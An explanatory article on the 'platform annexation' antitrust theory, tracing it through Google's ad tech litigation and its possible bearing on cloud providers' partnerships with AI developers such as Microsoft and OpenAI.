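# Platform annexation: Athey and Scott Morton's antitrust theory and its bearing on AI partnerships

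## The argument of the 2022 paper

Platform annexation is a theory in antitrust economics about how a leading platform can weaken its competitors. A platform is a business that connects two or more groups of users, such as buyers and sellers, who each gain from the other's presence. Many people use several competing platforms, often through a tool such as a price-comparison site or software that lists a seller's goods on several marketplaces. According to the theory, a leading platform harms competition when it controls such a tool and runs it so that people stop using its rivals.

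Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton set out the argument in a draft called *Platform Annexation* (2021) and published a revised version under the same title in the *Antitrust Law Journal* (2022). Athey is an economist at Stanford. Scott Morton, an economist at Yale, was deputy assistant attorney general for economics in the US Justice Department's antitrust division in 2011 and 2012. Both have worked for companies with a stake in such questions. In the published disclosure, Scott Morton lists antitrust litigation consulting for Amazon, Apple and Microsoft within the previous three years. Athey lists consulting for News Corporation, Oracle and Microsoft, along with board seats at Expedia and several other companies. The draft had listed Microsoft for Athey only. Neither names Google, whose advertising business is the draft's main case, as a client.

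The draft deals with ride-hailing, online marketplaces and digital advertising, but does not discuss AI developers. Its theory may still bear on deals in which a large technology company gives an AI developer money or computing power in return for equity, revenue, technology rights or cloud business, as Microsoft has done with OpenAI. Athey and Scott Morton later modelled how market power among AI suppliers affects prices, wages and welfare in the countries that buy from them, in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025).

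### Platforms and multi-homing

Athey and Scott Morton begin with ride-hailing. A rider may have accounts with Uber, Lyft and Via and check all three before a trip, and a driver may keep more than one app open while waiting for a fare. Economists call this multi-homing. A rider who uses only Uber is single-homing.

The distinction matters because of network effects, the gain to each user when more people use the same platform or market. Suppose 100 drivers work for one company and 20 others for a smaller one. A rider who single-homes on the smaller company can reach only 20 drivers and will probably leave for the larger one, and drivers will follow, which gives the larger firm the advantage of size. A rider with both apps can reach all 120 drivers, and one more driver at either company shortens that rider's wait. The network effect then operates across the whole market, so riders benefit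 from a large pool of drivers while the companies still compete for each trip.

Competition between platforms holds down the take rate, which is the gap between what buyers pay and what sellers receive. If a rider pays $20 and the driver gets $15, the platform takes $5. A platform that widens the gap while its users multi-home will lose trips to a rival, because its fares are too high or its pay is too low. Multi-homing also helps new platforms. They normally need sellers to attract buyers and buyers to attract sellers, but they can start small if people can add them to the platforms they already use.

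Ride-hailing is a less clear example than it looks, because riders do little multi-homing unaided. In the data used in *Customers' Multihoming Behavior in Ride-Hailing*, a study of Uber and Lyft, 83.4% of riders took rides with only one of the two companies. The other 16.6% considered both only an estimated 43.4% of the time. *Competing Platforms and Transport Equilibrium*, which fits a model to data from two large platforms in New York City, supports the economists' view that multi-homing is valuable. In that model, removing barriers to simultaneous multi-homing improves efficiency and lowers prices, while a merger of the platforms improves efficiency but raises fares.

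This is why tools matter. An app that searches every car service at once removes most of the effort. In a February 2026 debate at the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Digital Competition Conference 2026*, Scott Morton pointed out that a tool also gathers many customers and can therefore bargain with platforms for better quality or more data (Scott Morton 2026, slides titled *Platform Annexation*).

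### Two versions of the definition

The March 2021 draft describes annexation as a practice in which a platform "takes control of adjacent tools, products, or services" and operates them so as to interfere with efficient multi-homing, and elsewhere as a type of merger. The published article describes it as a practice in which a platform "possesses or acquires complementary multi-homing tools" and operates them in a way that restricts or lessens efficient multi-homing.

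The word "possesses" in the new wording extends the theory to tools that the platform built itself or has owned for years, so it covers everyday conduct as well as takeovers. But the published article also narrows the theory by defining a multi-homing tool as any functionality that helps a consumer deal with the relevant platforms and that people adopt partly because it lowers the cost of using several. A neighbouring product that nobody adopts for that reason would seem to fall outside the theory. The boundary is not entirely clear, since the published abstract of *Platform Annexation* (2022) still refers to "multi-homing tools or other adjacent products".

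Both versions require that a platform control a tool and use it against multi-homing, so a platform that owns a comparison app and runs it fairly has not annexed it. The published article adds that annexation often overlaps with antitrust categories such as tying (selling one product only together with another), bundling and mergers. Each category includes harmless and even helpful cases, which is one reason Athey and Scott Morton wanted a separate analysis.

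### How annexation works

In the draft's hypothetical example, travellers use an app to plan journeys across trains, the subway and two car services, X and Y. While the app is independent, it succeeds by pleasing travellers, so its owner includes every useful option and would want to add any new car service that opened.

Then X buys the app. X can list its own cars first, offer rides to its own drivers before others, and withhold the technical connections that public transport operators need. Athey and Scott Morton consider the most powerful change to often be a reduction in interoperability, which is the ability of one firm's product to work with another's on workable terms. X can make its own app work worse with Y, so Y loses riders. X can also stop other companies' apps from working properly with X, which keeps new tools out of the market.

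Y now gets fewer trips. Drivers follow the riders to X, which improves X's service and worsens Y's. Travellers who rely on the app alone have in effect become single-homing customers of X, whether or not they meant to. With fewer riders and drivers, Y has higher costs per trip and less to offer either group, and may close. X can then raise its take rate and has less reason to improve its service.

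Once the drivers have moved, X is the more convenient service, so travellers may notice no harm from the biased app and have little reason to object. The large loss comes later, when Y is no longer there to hold X's prices down.

### A numerical example

The paper has no numbers of this kind, so the following example is invented. Each of 100 sellers makes one $100 trade per period. Platform A handles 60 of the trades and platform B handles 40, and each platform keeps 10% of every trade it handles. B has fixed costs of $350 per period, so it earns a $50 profit. A controls the tool that sellers use to choose between platforms and uses it to steer 10 trades away from B. Each steered seller is $1 worse off.

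| | A's trades | B's trades | Take rate | A's revenue | B's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 60 | 40 | 10% | $600 | $400 |
| During steering | 70 | 30 | 10% | $700 | $300 |
| After B exits | 100 | 0 | 20% | $2,000 | $0 |

B can no longer cover its costs and closes. A then doubles its take rate. The steering itself cost sellers $10, but the higher rate raises their total fees from $1,000 to $2,000 per period (ignoring any trades that it drives away).

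Switching to an independent tool costs $5. No steered seller will pay that to avoid a $1 loss, and B is gone before the losses add up. A single seller can't save B by switching either, because one extra trade lifts B's revenue only to $310. If all ten switched together, at a total cost of $50, B would be back at $400 and all 100 sellers would avoid the extra $1,000 per period. Ninety of them would benefit without paying anything. This free-riding problem is central to Athey and Scott Morton's argument. Each person who multi-homes helps keep platforms competitive, but most of the benefit goes to other people.

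The outcome in the example depends heavily on B's thin margin and on the sellers acting separately. With fixed costs of $250, B would have survived the loss of ten trades. Ten sellers who could see B's accounts might well come to an arrangement. If five of them switched, B would just break even, so a seller who knew that four others had switched would gain by being the fifth. An arrangement would be much harder for thousands of sellers who don't know how close the smaller platform is to failing.

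### Why the authors compare it to horizontal conduct

Antitrust law treats horizontal deals, which are between direct competitors, with more suspicion than vertical deals, which are between firms at different stages of supply. A platform buying a tool looks like a vertical deal, but Athey and Scott Morton argue that conflicts of interest make that label misleading.

Athey and Scott Morton illustrate double marginalization with Costco's rotisserie chickens. If the chicken supplier has market power, it charges Costco a markup. Costco then adds its own markup to that price, and shoppers pay for both. If Costco produces the chickens itself, it adds only one markup to the cost of production, so it charges less and sells more. Integration removes a conflict between supplier and retailer, and shoppers share in the gain. Athey and Scott Morton accept this theory but say that whether a particular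 merger delivers the gain is an empirical question.

Athey and Scott Morton argue that a platform's purchase of a tool creates a conflict of interest. An independent tool for sellers is designed to get them the best return, whichever platform offers it. The platform would rather have the trade pass through its own system, and it earns more when the seller receives less. An independent tool for buyers is designed to find a low price, while the platform may profit from a higher one. After the purchase, the tool is designed partly to maximise the platform's profit. This harms a rival platform, and in that respect the result is similar to when two direct competitors stop competing.

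The comparison shows persuasively that annexation and ordinary vertical mergers can have different effects, but less persuasively that they belong in separate categories. Economists have long recognised that some vertical mergers lead to foreclosure, cutting rivals off from the customers or inputs they need to compete, and Athey and Scott Morton liken annexation to such a merger in a footnote to the draft. A tool that charges its users a markup also poses the same problem as the chicken supplier, so a platform that bought it could in principle produce both the ordinary vertical gain and the new conflict. The label matters mainly because it affects whether regulators presume benefits until someone shows harm. Athey and Scott Morton want them to start from "substantial skepticism".

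American merger policy has since moved somewhat in this direction. The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued Merger Guidelines in 2023, and *Guideline 9* covers platform mergers that can threaten competition even though the target is neither a direct competitor of the platform nor in a traditional vertical relationship with it. These include buying services that help people take part in several platforms, such as price-comparison tools and software for managing listings. The guideline does not cite the article. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, has confirmed that the guidelines remain in effect. In January, Brown (2026) reported in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* that the agency was using them for mergers involving AI.

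### Objections to the theory

"Platform Annexation" accepts that the strategy would fail if all users switched at once when the tool stopped serving them, but it gives several reasons to expect that they won't. The early harm may be too small to notice, and the platform can disguise it, for instance by delaying improvements to the parts of the tool that work with rivals. Switching tools takes time and money, and the platform can reward users who stay, perhaps with better data about their own sales. If a company tries to launch a fairer tool, the platform refuses to connect with it properly and may be giving its own tool away. As the smaller platform shrinks, a tool for reaching it also becomes less valuable, which reduces demand for a new one. These reasons are plausible, but their strength will vary from one market to another, and the theory cannot establish it in advance.

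A more technical objection is the single monopoly profit argument. Customers will pay only so much for a product and its accessories together, so a monopolist that charges more for the accessory must charge less for the main product. It therefore gains nothing by extending its power from one to the other. Athey and Scott Morton answer that this reasoning takes the monopolist's power in the main market as given and assumes that the neighbouring market is competitive, whereas annexation changes how much power the platform has in both. In the invented example, A could not have charged 20% while B was open, because sellers would have left. A was therefore not earning the full monopoly profit, and it used steering to obtain it.

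This is probably their strongest reply, because it rests on established formal work. They cite Michael Whinston's 1990 paper on tying, which showed that when a related product has economies of scale, a monopolist that ties its own version to its main product can leave competitors with too few customers to enter. Athey and Scott Morton expect multi-homing tools to have such economies, since software is expensive to develop and improves with user data.

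The third objection is that platforms often make tools better, and Athey and Scott Morton concede much of this. They note that Amazon introduced the Kindle because better hardware could greatly improve the reading of digital books, and Amazon stood to gain from the extra book sales. Platforms and tools depend on each other, and if nobody else is investing enough in tools, customers benefit when the platform does. The case is clearer still for smaller platforms, which gain when people multi-home because their growth has to come from people who already use the leader. Few people would adopt a small platform's tool if it did not also work with the large one.

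Athey and Scott Morton rely heavily on market position, because leaders have a reason to obstruct multi-homing and smaller firms have a reason to encourage it. This is a useful first test, but it cannot settle every case. Amazon, for example, was already a large bookseller when it launched the Kindle. A leading platform might also improve a tool and bias it in the same year, and the draft contains no method for weighing the improvement against the bias.

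Athey and Scott Morton apply the same test to exclusive contracts, which they consider similar in economic effect to tool manipulation because both reduce multi-homing. A newcomer can increase competition by signing up an important group of sellers exclusively, which gives buyers a reason to try it, but a dominant firm can use the same kind of contract to keep newcomers out. On this view, a platform can get much of the effect of annexation without buying anything.

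### When the authors expect harm

Athey and Scott Morton consider harm from a platform-owned tool most likely when the platform, the tool or both start with a large market share, or when the platform has exclusive access to something others need, such as a group of users or a body of data. Harm also depends on network effects or economies of scale in the platform market, because without them a rival that lost some trade could carry on much as before. And something has to stop users from moving to a better tool. Where competition forces the platform to keep its tools useful and open to rivals, they see no case for intervention. Where the conditions for harm hold, they favour close scrutiny of mergers and, in many cases, requiring interoperability.

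The 2021 draft supports all this with verbal reasoning and cases. It has no formal model of annexation and no new data, so it cannot show how large a platform must be before the danger becomes serious, or how much steering would drive out a rival.

Later formal work suggests that a platform's incentive to shut out a competitor also depends on the kind of network effect. *Foreclosure Incentives with Network Effects* (Johnen and Shekhar 2026) models a platform that sells its own product and also supplies a competing seller. A customer values the platform's product at r + θ(x₁ + αx₂), before subtracting the price, where r is the customer's basic liking for the good, x₁ is the platform's own sales, x₂ is the competitor's sales, and θ is the strength of network effects. α, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much the competitor's sales make the platform's own product more valuable. Compared with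 a market without network effects, the platform has more reason to shut out the competitor when α is low, because the competitor's growth mostly draws customers away, and less reason when α is high, because the competitor adds value to everything on the platform. The paper finds the same pattern for steering.

This is less of a difficulty for the annexation theory than it first appears. Widespread multi-homing spreads network effects across the market, which looks like a high α, but the model's platform collects a fee on each of its competitor's sales, whereas an annexing platform earns nothing from trades on a rival platform. The model also holds α fixed, while a platform that annexes a tool is trying to lower it by ending the multi-homing through which its rival's users benefit everyone else.

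## Google's purchase of DoubleClick as a test of the theory

The main real-world example in the 2021 draft is Google's purchase of DoubleClick, a company that made advertising software for websites. Athey and Scott Morton relied largely on a British market study and a lawsuit brought by Texas. A US federal court and the European Commission have since ruled on much of the same conduct.

### How a newspaper sells ad space

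The draft uses the New York Times as its example. The newspaper sets aside blocks of space for ads on its web pages and wants the best price for each. Software called a publisher ad server manages those blocks and chooses which ad fills them. An ad exchange is a marketplace that matches publishers with advertisers, usually through an auction that runs while the page loads. In the theory's terms, the exchange is the platform and the ad server is the publisher's multi-homing tool, because the newspaper can use it to compare offers from several exchanges.

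DoubleClick made the leading ad server in the mid-2000s, and the New York Times used it. Like the travel app before its sale, DoubleClick had good reason to connect its customers to any new exchange.

Google agreed to buy DoubleClick in 2007 and completed the purchase in 2008. Athey and Scott Morton cite an estimate that DoubleClick then had at least 60% of the market for publishers' tools. DoubleClick was also launching an ad exchange at about that time. Its ad server later became known as DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), and its exchange as AdX.

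### What changed under Google

According to the draft, Google changed the ad server to favour AdX, partly by letting AdX see competing bids before it placed its own. Suppose a rival exchange offers $4 for a newspaper's ad space and an advertiser on AdX would pay up to $6 (the figures are invented). Without seeing the rival's bid, AdX might offer $3.50 and lose, or $5.50 and win. If it can see the bid, it can offer $4.01 and win. The newspaper may get less for the space, and the rival loses auctions that it would sometimes have won.

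Google also connected AdX to its existing search advertisers, many of them small, and did not pass their bids to other exchanges, so publishers could reach those advertisers only through AdX.

The draft's main explanation for why publishers kept using an ad server that no longer worked purely for them is that Google could refuse to connect AdX to any new ad server. A publisher that switched therefore risked losing a large group of advertisers in return for a fairer comparison among smaller exchanges. Switching was also expensive, and Google disclosed little about its prices and fees, so publishers struggled to work out what staying cost them. Software companies that might have built a better ad server could foresee these obstacles and had little reason to try.

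The American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group, had warned of similar problems while regulators were reviewing the deal. In the passages that Athey and Scott Morton quote, it said that advertisers using Google's tools might get poorer data about campaigns they ran elsewhere, and that advertisers using other tools might get poorer data about their Google campaigns. It said Google might use DoubleClick's publisher tools to raise rival advertising networks' costs, and that those networks could wither "due to a lack of scale". It also asked whether Google would exploit sensitive information from publishers and advertisers.

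The warning is useful evidence because the institute, unlike Athey and Scott Morton, wrote without knowing what Google would do. The institute predicted Google's methods better than it predicted the markets where Google would use them. It worried mainly about search advertising and AdSense, Google's network for placing ads on other companies' websites, but the American case that Google lost concerned ad servers and exchanges.

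### What the court and the Commission found

On 17 April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, of the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two markets: publisher ad servers and ad exchanges. Both findings concern display ads on the open web, meaning ordinary websites but not apps, social media or search results. Google held 91% of the ad server market at issue, according to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026). Brinkema rejected the government's claim about a third market, the networks through which advertisers reach publishers.

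She also found that Google had unlawfully tied AdX to DFP. Publishers had to use Google's ad server to get real-time bids from AdX. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) describes policies Google added that further helped AdX. "First Look" gave AdX an early chance to buy a space, "Last Look" let it respond to a rival's bid, and "Unified Pricing Rules" stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges.

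Brinkema treated Google's purchase of DoubleClick differently from Google's later use of it. The government had also challenged Google's 2011 purchase of Admeld, whose software helped publishers get better prices from several ad networks and exchanges. Admeld arguably fits the definition of a multi-homing tool better than DoubleClick. NewsNation's *Google’s digital ad network declared an illegal monopoly* quotes Brinkema's conclusion that the government "failed to show that the DoubleClick and Admeld acquisitions were anticompetitive". She accepted that both purchases had helped Google gain monopoly power, but concluded that "when viewed in isolation" they did not prove Google had gained it by excluding competitors. She also noted that both deals had passed regulatory review, according to Fenwick's *DOJ's Monopolization Wins Against Google May Spur Greater Enforcement Activity*.

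The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025. It found that Google was dominant in publisher ad servers and in the tools advertisers use to buy space on the open web, and that Google had used both positions to favour its ad exchange, AdX, since at least 2014. The decision fits the annexation theory more closely than the American ruling does, because the Commission treated Google's power as coming from the tools on each side of the exchange, and the exchange as benefiting from it.

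The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, disputes the tying finding in *Ad Tech Decision Against Google Rests on Shaky Legal Reasoning* (2025). It argues that real-time access to AdX is not a separate product but a design decision about how Google's exchange works with competing ad servers, which a court should judge under the rules on refusing to deal with rivals or favouring one's own products. Athey and Scott Morton take the opposite view of the same facts. They say that when a platform works better with its own tool than with others, one can think of this as a kind of tying. Brinkema's ruling supports their reading. If a higher court adopts the think tank's reading instead, much of the conduct that the theory describes would be harder to challenge in the United States, because American courts seldom force a company to deal with its rivals.

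### How far the findings support the theory

The best-supported step in the theory is that Google controlled the tool and used it to hinder publishers from dealing with rival exchanges on equal terms. Athey and Scott Morton relied on allegations and a market study for much of this, but both the court and the Commission have since reached similar findings.

The findings also support the claim that publishers stayed because they needed Google's advertisers, but they give much less support to the idea that users fail to notice the harm. Montoya describes policies that Google's customers found coercive and unfair, and publishers tried to get around them. From about 2014, many publishers adopted header bidding, in which a website asks several exchanges for bids before it calls its ad server. Prebid, a free and open-source program, became the usual way to do this. A new multi-homing tool therefore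 appeared, although the draft describes a lack of entry by competing tool providers. Publishers still needed DFP because AdX stayed outside Prebid. Exclusive access to advertisers therefore seems more important in this case than inattention or free-riding.

In the last step of the theory, rivals fade away and the platform raises its take rate. The case fits this step only loosely. Brinkema found that for more than a decade AdX had kept about 20% of what advertisers paid, and that this was above the competitive level. That is strong evidence of market power. But the fee stayed high rather than rising, and competing exchanges such as PubMatic are still in business. A platform that can keep a high fee for a decade may not need to drive out its rivals and then raise its price.

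The most doubtful part is the role of the purchase itself. DoubleClick was launching an exchange around the time of the sale, so it would have had some reason to favour that exchange even if Google had never bought the company. Google brought many advertisers, which made the conflict of interest more serious, but nobody can observe what an independent DoubleClick would have done. The case also involves a leading tool helping a new platform, AdX, become the leader, though the draft's conditions for harm allow for this.

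All this supports the published article's broader definition, which does not depend on a merger. Google's later conduct broke the law even though the government could not prove that the purchases did. The case is less useful to a regulator who has to rule on a merger before any such conduct has taken place. Brinkema also relied on existing tying and monopolisation law. The theory's distinctive advice is to be more sceptical of the merger, and the government lost on that point.

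### Opening the interfaces or selling the exchange

Athey and Scott Morton call mandatory interoperability "one obvious remedy". The platform would have to give outsiders the same interfaces it gives its own tool. Competing ad servers, for example, would get any connection to AdX that DFP uses to request and receive bids. They find this remedy most attractive where the platform gained its power by making its products work worse with others, because restoring interoperability may not be hard in a market that once had it.

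Athey and Scott Morton add that other remedies, including divestiture, may be appropriate, but the draft gives no test for when. Kades (2020), who has written on interoperability with Scott Morton, told Congress in a discussion of social networks that interoperability could complement a divestiture or stand on its own. Sharing an interface leaves the owner's conflict of interest in place. The draft's reasoning therefore suggests that a sale becomes more attractive if the owner can keep finding new ways to favour itself that a court order does not cover.

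The US Department of Justice made roughly this argument in its closing brief, when it described Google's unlawful conduct as "mutating" and said that only structural changes would end the monopolies. Google replied that a forced sale would be disproportionate because the court had found no unlawful acquisition, according to Digiday's *Everything you need to know about the closing stages*. Google also told the court that the government's lead economist had agreed, under questioning by the judge, that well-designed and properly enforced rules of conduct would make a sale unnecessary.

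Brinkema sided mostly with Google on 2 September 2026. The table compares her decision with what the Department of Justice and 17 states had wanted.

| | What the plaintiffs sought | What the judge decided |
|---|---|---|
| AdX | A sale | Google keeps it, but AdX must send real-time bids to rival ad servers and through Prebid |
| DFP's final auction logic | Release as open-source software | No release, but DFP must work with Prebid and with rival exchanges as it does with AdX |
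| The rest of DFP | A sale under certain conditions | No sale |
| Length of the order | 15 years | Six years |

Judge Brinkema considered a sale "neither realistic nor needed", as quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Montoya reports several of her reasons: a break-up would be complex, the plaintiffs had no committed buyer, and courts do not normally order one for unlawful tying. She also thought that AI might threaten the stability and growth of open-web display advertising. Montoya objects that she played down evidence that Google replaced each abandoned policy with a new one, the evidence that matters most in choosing between a sale and rules of conduct.

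The order is close to the remedy in the draft and goes further in some respects. Google must share auction data with competitors, and its buying tool for advertisers may not favour AdX when it places bids. The Department of Justice (2026) called the result "substantial relief". If the order works, it will also help show why publishers stayed with Google's ad server. If many publishers move to other ad servers once AdX's bids are available there, they probably stayed because they feared losing advertisers. If few move, switching costs or the quality of Google's software may explain more than the theory suggests.

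Athey and Scott Morton expected interoperability to be "fairly straightforward" in settings like this, but the negotiations since September suggest otherwise. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*, describes the 41-page proposed judgment that the two sides filed on 2 October with their disagreements in square brackets. The plaintiffs want AdX opened to rivals within six months, while Google wants twelve, with up to 24 months for publishers outside the United States. They also disagree about access to data and the powers of the court's monitor. Some of this is bargaining, but the work involves more than publishing an interface. Brinkema's opinion allows 15 months for it, and Montoya estimates that the order will have about five years to end the monopolies.

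The Commission has taken a harder line. Its preliminary view in 2025 was that only selling part of Google's ad business would resolve the conflict of interest, and *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this position with Brinkema's. Regulators who broadly agree about what Google did can therefore still disagree about whether it should keep both the exchange and the tool.

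The American remedy may still change. Brinkema had not signed the proposed judgment by 6 October, and the Department of Justice had left open an appeal against her refusal to order a sale, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Google said in 2025 that it would appeal against the finding on its publisher tools. In late October 2026, Gannett, the Daily Mail and other publishers urged a New York judge not to let Google pause a trial of their own claims, arguing that Google's appeal in the Virginia case would not disrupt theirs, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

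## The case that AI partnerships can work as annexation

Google owned both an ad exchange and the tool that publishers used to compare exchanges, whereas Microsoft has only a minority stake in OpenAI and a set of contracts, which have become much less restrictive since the start of 2025. The annexation theory could still apply if deals of this kind give a large company power over a tool that people use to reach several competing platforms. Whether they do depends on what counts as the platform and what counts as the tool, and there are at least three plausible answers. All three are inferences from the theory, not claims that Athey and Scott Morton have made.

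### The terms between Microsoft and OpenAI

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). Cloud providers, such as Microsoft's Azure, rent out the computing power that AI developers need in huge amounts to train and run their models. Microsoft published looser terms in January 2025 (Microsoft, 2025), and OpenAI published two further revisions (OpenAI, 2025, 2026). In the table, an API is the interface through which other companies' software uses a model, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can.

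| | Where OpenAI could get computing power | Which clouds could host its API | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Azure only | No API yet | Microsoft invests $1 billion |
| January 2025 | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | Azure only | Each company shares some revenue with the other |
| October 2025 | Any provider, but OpenAI must buy a further $250 billion of Azure services | Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers | Revenue sharing lasts until an expert panel verifies AGI |
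| April 2026 | Any provider, with Azure as the primary one | Any cloud | OpenAI pays a share through 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays none |

The October 2025 agreement left Microsoft with about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI without OpenAI. The remaining exclusivity still mattered when OpenAI later announced a partnership with Amazon. A joint statement on Microsoft's blog specified that "stateless" API calls, which a model handles without keeping a record of earlier ones, would run on Azure even if they resulted from the work with Amazon.

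Microsoft gave up that right in April 2026. In exchange, it no longer pays OpenAI a share of the revenue from OpenAI products it resells, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. New OpenAI products still go to Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported a revision in late July, but the terms are the same as April's.

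Microsoft and OpenAI remain closely tied. OpenAI generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). That was more than Microsoft earned from Xbox, and more than it earned from search and advertising.

### What the FTC staff found

The most detailed official account of such deals is the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). FTC staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic, using internal documents the companies supplied up to September 2024. The staff removed many names and figures, so it is often unclear which partnership a finding concerns. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, both commissioners at the time, issued a partly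 dissenting statement (cited by the law firm Troutman, 2025).

The staff found that the cloud companies had acquired significant equity and some revenue-sharing rights. By public accounts, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. The deals also left open the possibility that a cloud company would buy its partner outright.

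Control rights varied more. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares, while Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024. At least one deal gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. At least one contained what the companies call parity terms, which barred the developer from releasing a new model through its own API before releasing it on its partner's cloud, and from keeping substantially better models for its direct customers.

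The developers also had to spend much of their investor's money on that investor's cloud services, an arrangement the staff call "circular spending". Anthropic, for example, reportedly agreed in 2023 to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. One cloud company listed the chance of a large spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

These commitments make it harder for a developer to use several clouds, and so do technical obstacles. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. Amazon and Google each design AI chips that customers can use only through their own clouds. A developer that has written its software for those chips would have to change chips as well if it changed cloud providers.

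The cloud companies also received information from their partners. At least one could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. All three cloud companies develop models that may compete with their partners'.

The evidence about contract terms is strong because it comes from the companies' own documents, but the evidence about harm is much weaker. The staff wrote that the deals "could" raise switching costs or limit other developers' access to computing power, and said that a proper analysis would need information from companies outside the study. Some of the terms have also changed since, most importantly OpenAI's exclusivity with Microsoft.

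### Clouds as the platforms

A cloud can be a platform in Athey and Scott Morton's sense, because it connects businesses that need software with companies that sell software through its catalogue. While OpenAI's API ran only on Azure, a company that kept its data with Amazon but wanted OpenAI's models had a reason to move at least some of its business to Microsoft. According to Bloomberg Law, the exclusivity boosted Microsoft's cloud sales in the early years of the AI boom. If enough customers had moved everything to Azure to avoid running two systems, multi-homing between clouds would have declined.

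But OpenAI's models are not a multi-homing tool in this market, because people don't adopt them to make it easier to use Azure and Amazon together. Microsoft's position was more like that of a television channel with exclusive rights to a popular sport. Athey and Scott Morton worry about exclusive contracts like this mainly when a dominant firm signs them. Amazon has long had the largest cloud business, so Microsoft was using its exclusive rights to catch up, which may well have increased competition.

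Annexation in this market would need a different kind of tool, such as software that lets a developer run the same program on several clouds or several makes of chip. OpenAI released one candidate in 2021, a program called Triton for writing AI chip software. A leading cloud company would be annexing software of this kind if it controlled a widely used example and let it work badly on competitors' chips. Triton would be hard to annex because it is open source, so anyone could copy it and maintain a version that works well on those chips.

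The cap on OpenAI's payments to Microsoft may give Microsoft more reason to favour Azure, even though OpenAI negotiated it as part of a looser deal. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, notes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds before April. The joint statement said that Microsoft's revenue share had always covered OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. If it still does, Microsoft earns something when a customer buys OpenAI's models through Amazon. Suppose, using invented figures, that Microsoft makes $30 from a sale through Azure and $20 from the same sale through Amazon, so steering the customer to Azure gains it only $10. Once OpenAI's payments reach their cap, the sale through Amazon brings Microsoft nothing directly, and steering the customer to Azure gains it the full $30.

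### AI models as the platforms

The theory fits better if the competing platforms are the AI models themselves. A business can use OpenAI's model for one task and Anthropic's for another, or switch when a better one appears. The benefits are much the same as those of using a second ride-hailing app.

Whether a model is a platform is debatable. A company that pays to send questions to a model is buying a service, and its purchase doesn't obviously make the model more useful to anyone else. A chatbot with a store of apps from other developers comes closer to the definition, since more users attract more apps. But in the theory, economies of scale can take the place of network effects. Those economies are large in AI because a developer has to pay for training before it earns anything from the model.

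There is less doubt that AI has multi-homing tools. Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure AI Model Catalog and Google's Vertex AI are marketplaces where customers can choose among models from several developers. The delivery company DoorDash, for instance, uses Bedrock to reach the models behind its voice assistant. Businesses adopt these marketplaces partly because they make it easy to use more than one model, which matches the 2022 article's definition of a multi-homing tool almost exactly. The companies that own the marketplaces also have their own models and large stakes in particular developers.

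The strongest case for concern is that Microsoft could disadvantage a new developer that offers a model through its catalogue. Microsoft could list the model late, run it on slower machines or leave out features that it provides for OpenAI's models. Many businesses would then choose OpenAI without knowing that a fair comparison might have led them to choose differently. The new developer would lose revenue that it needed for its next round of training, its models would fall behind, and OpenAI could later charge more. Microsoft would gain through its stake in OpenAI and its share of OpenAI's revenue. This conduct would count as annexation, though the FTC staff did not accuse any cloud company of it.

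The information cloud companies receive makes the comparison with Google closer. Like an exchange that sees competing bids, a cloud company that can see a developer's customer numbers and weekly revenue could work out where its own model is losing to the developer's and adjust its prices or features there.

The parity terms are harder to judge. They keep the marketplace up to date, which helps customers who use it to compare models. They also stop a developer from winning direct customers with an earlier or better version, so more customers may depend on a marketplace the developer doesn't control. The terms would matter most if the marketplace's owner later favoured one developer.

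Microsoft profits from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it currently has little to gain from pushing customers from one to the other. It recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic in the quarter to June 2026, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026), and it relies on a mix of its own and other companies' models. According to Malik, it has also put Anthropic's Claude models into parts of Copilot, its AI assistant. Microsoft could still gain by favouring both companies over a developer in which it has no stake.

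Windsurf and Cursor, two editors that help software developers write code with AI, have let users choose among several companies' models. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude at short notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase then fell through. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and licensed its technology, the AI company Cognition bought the rest of the business, and Claude returned to the editor.

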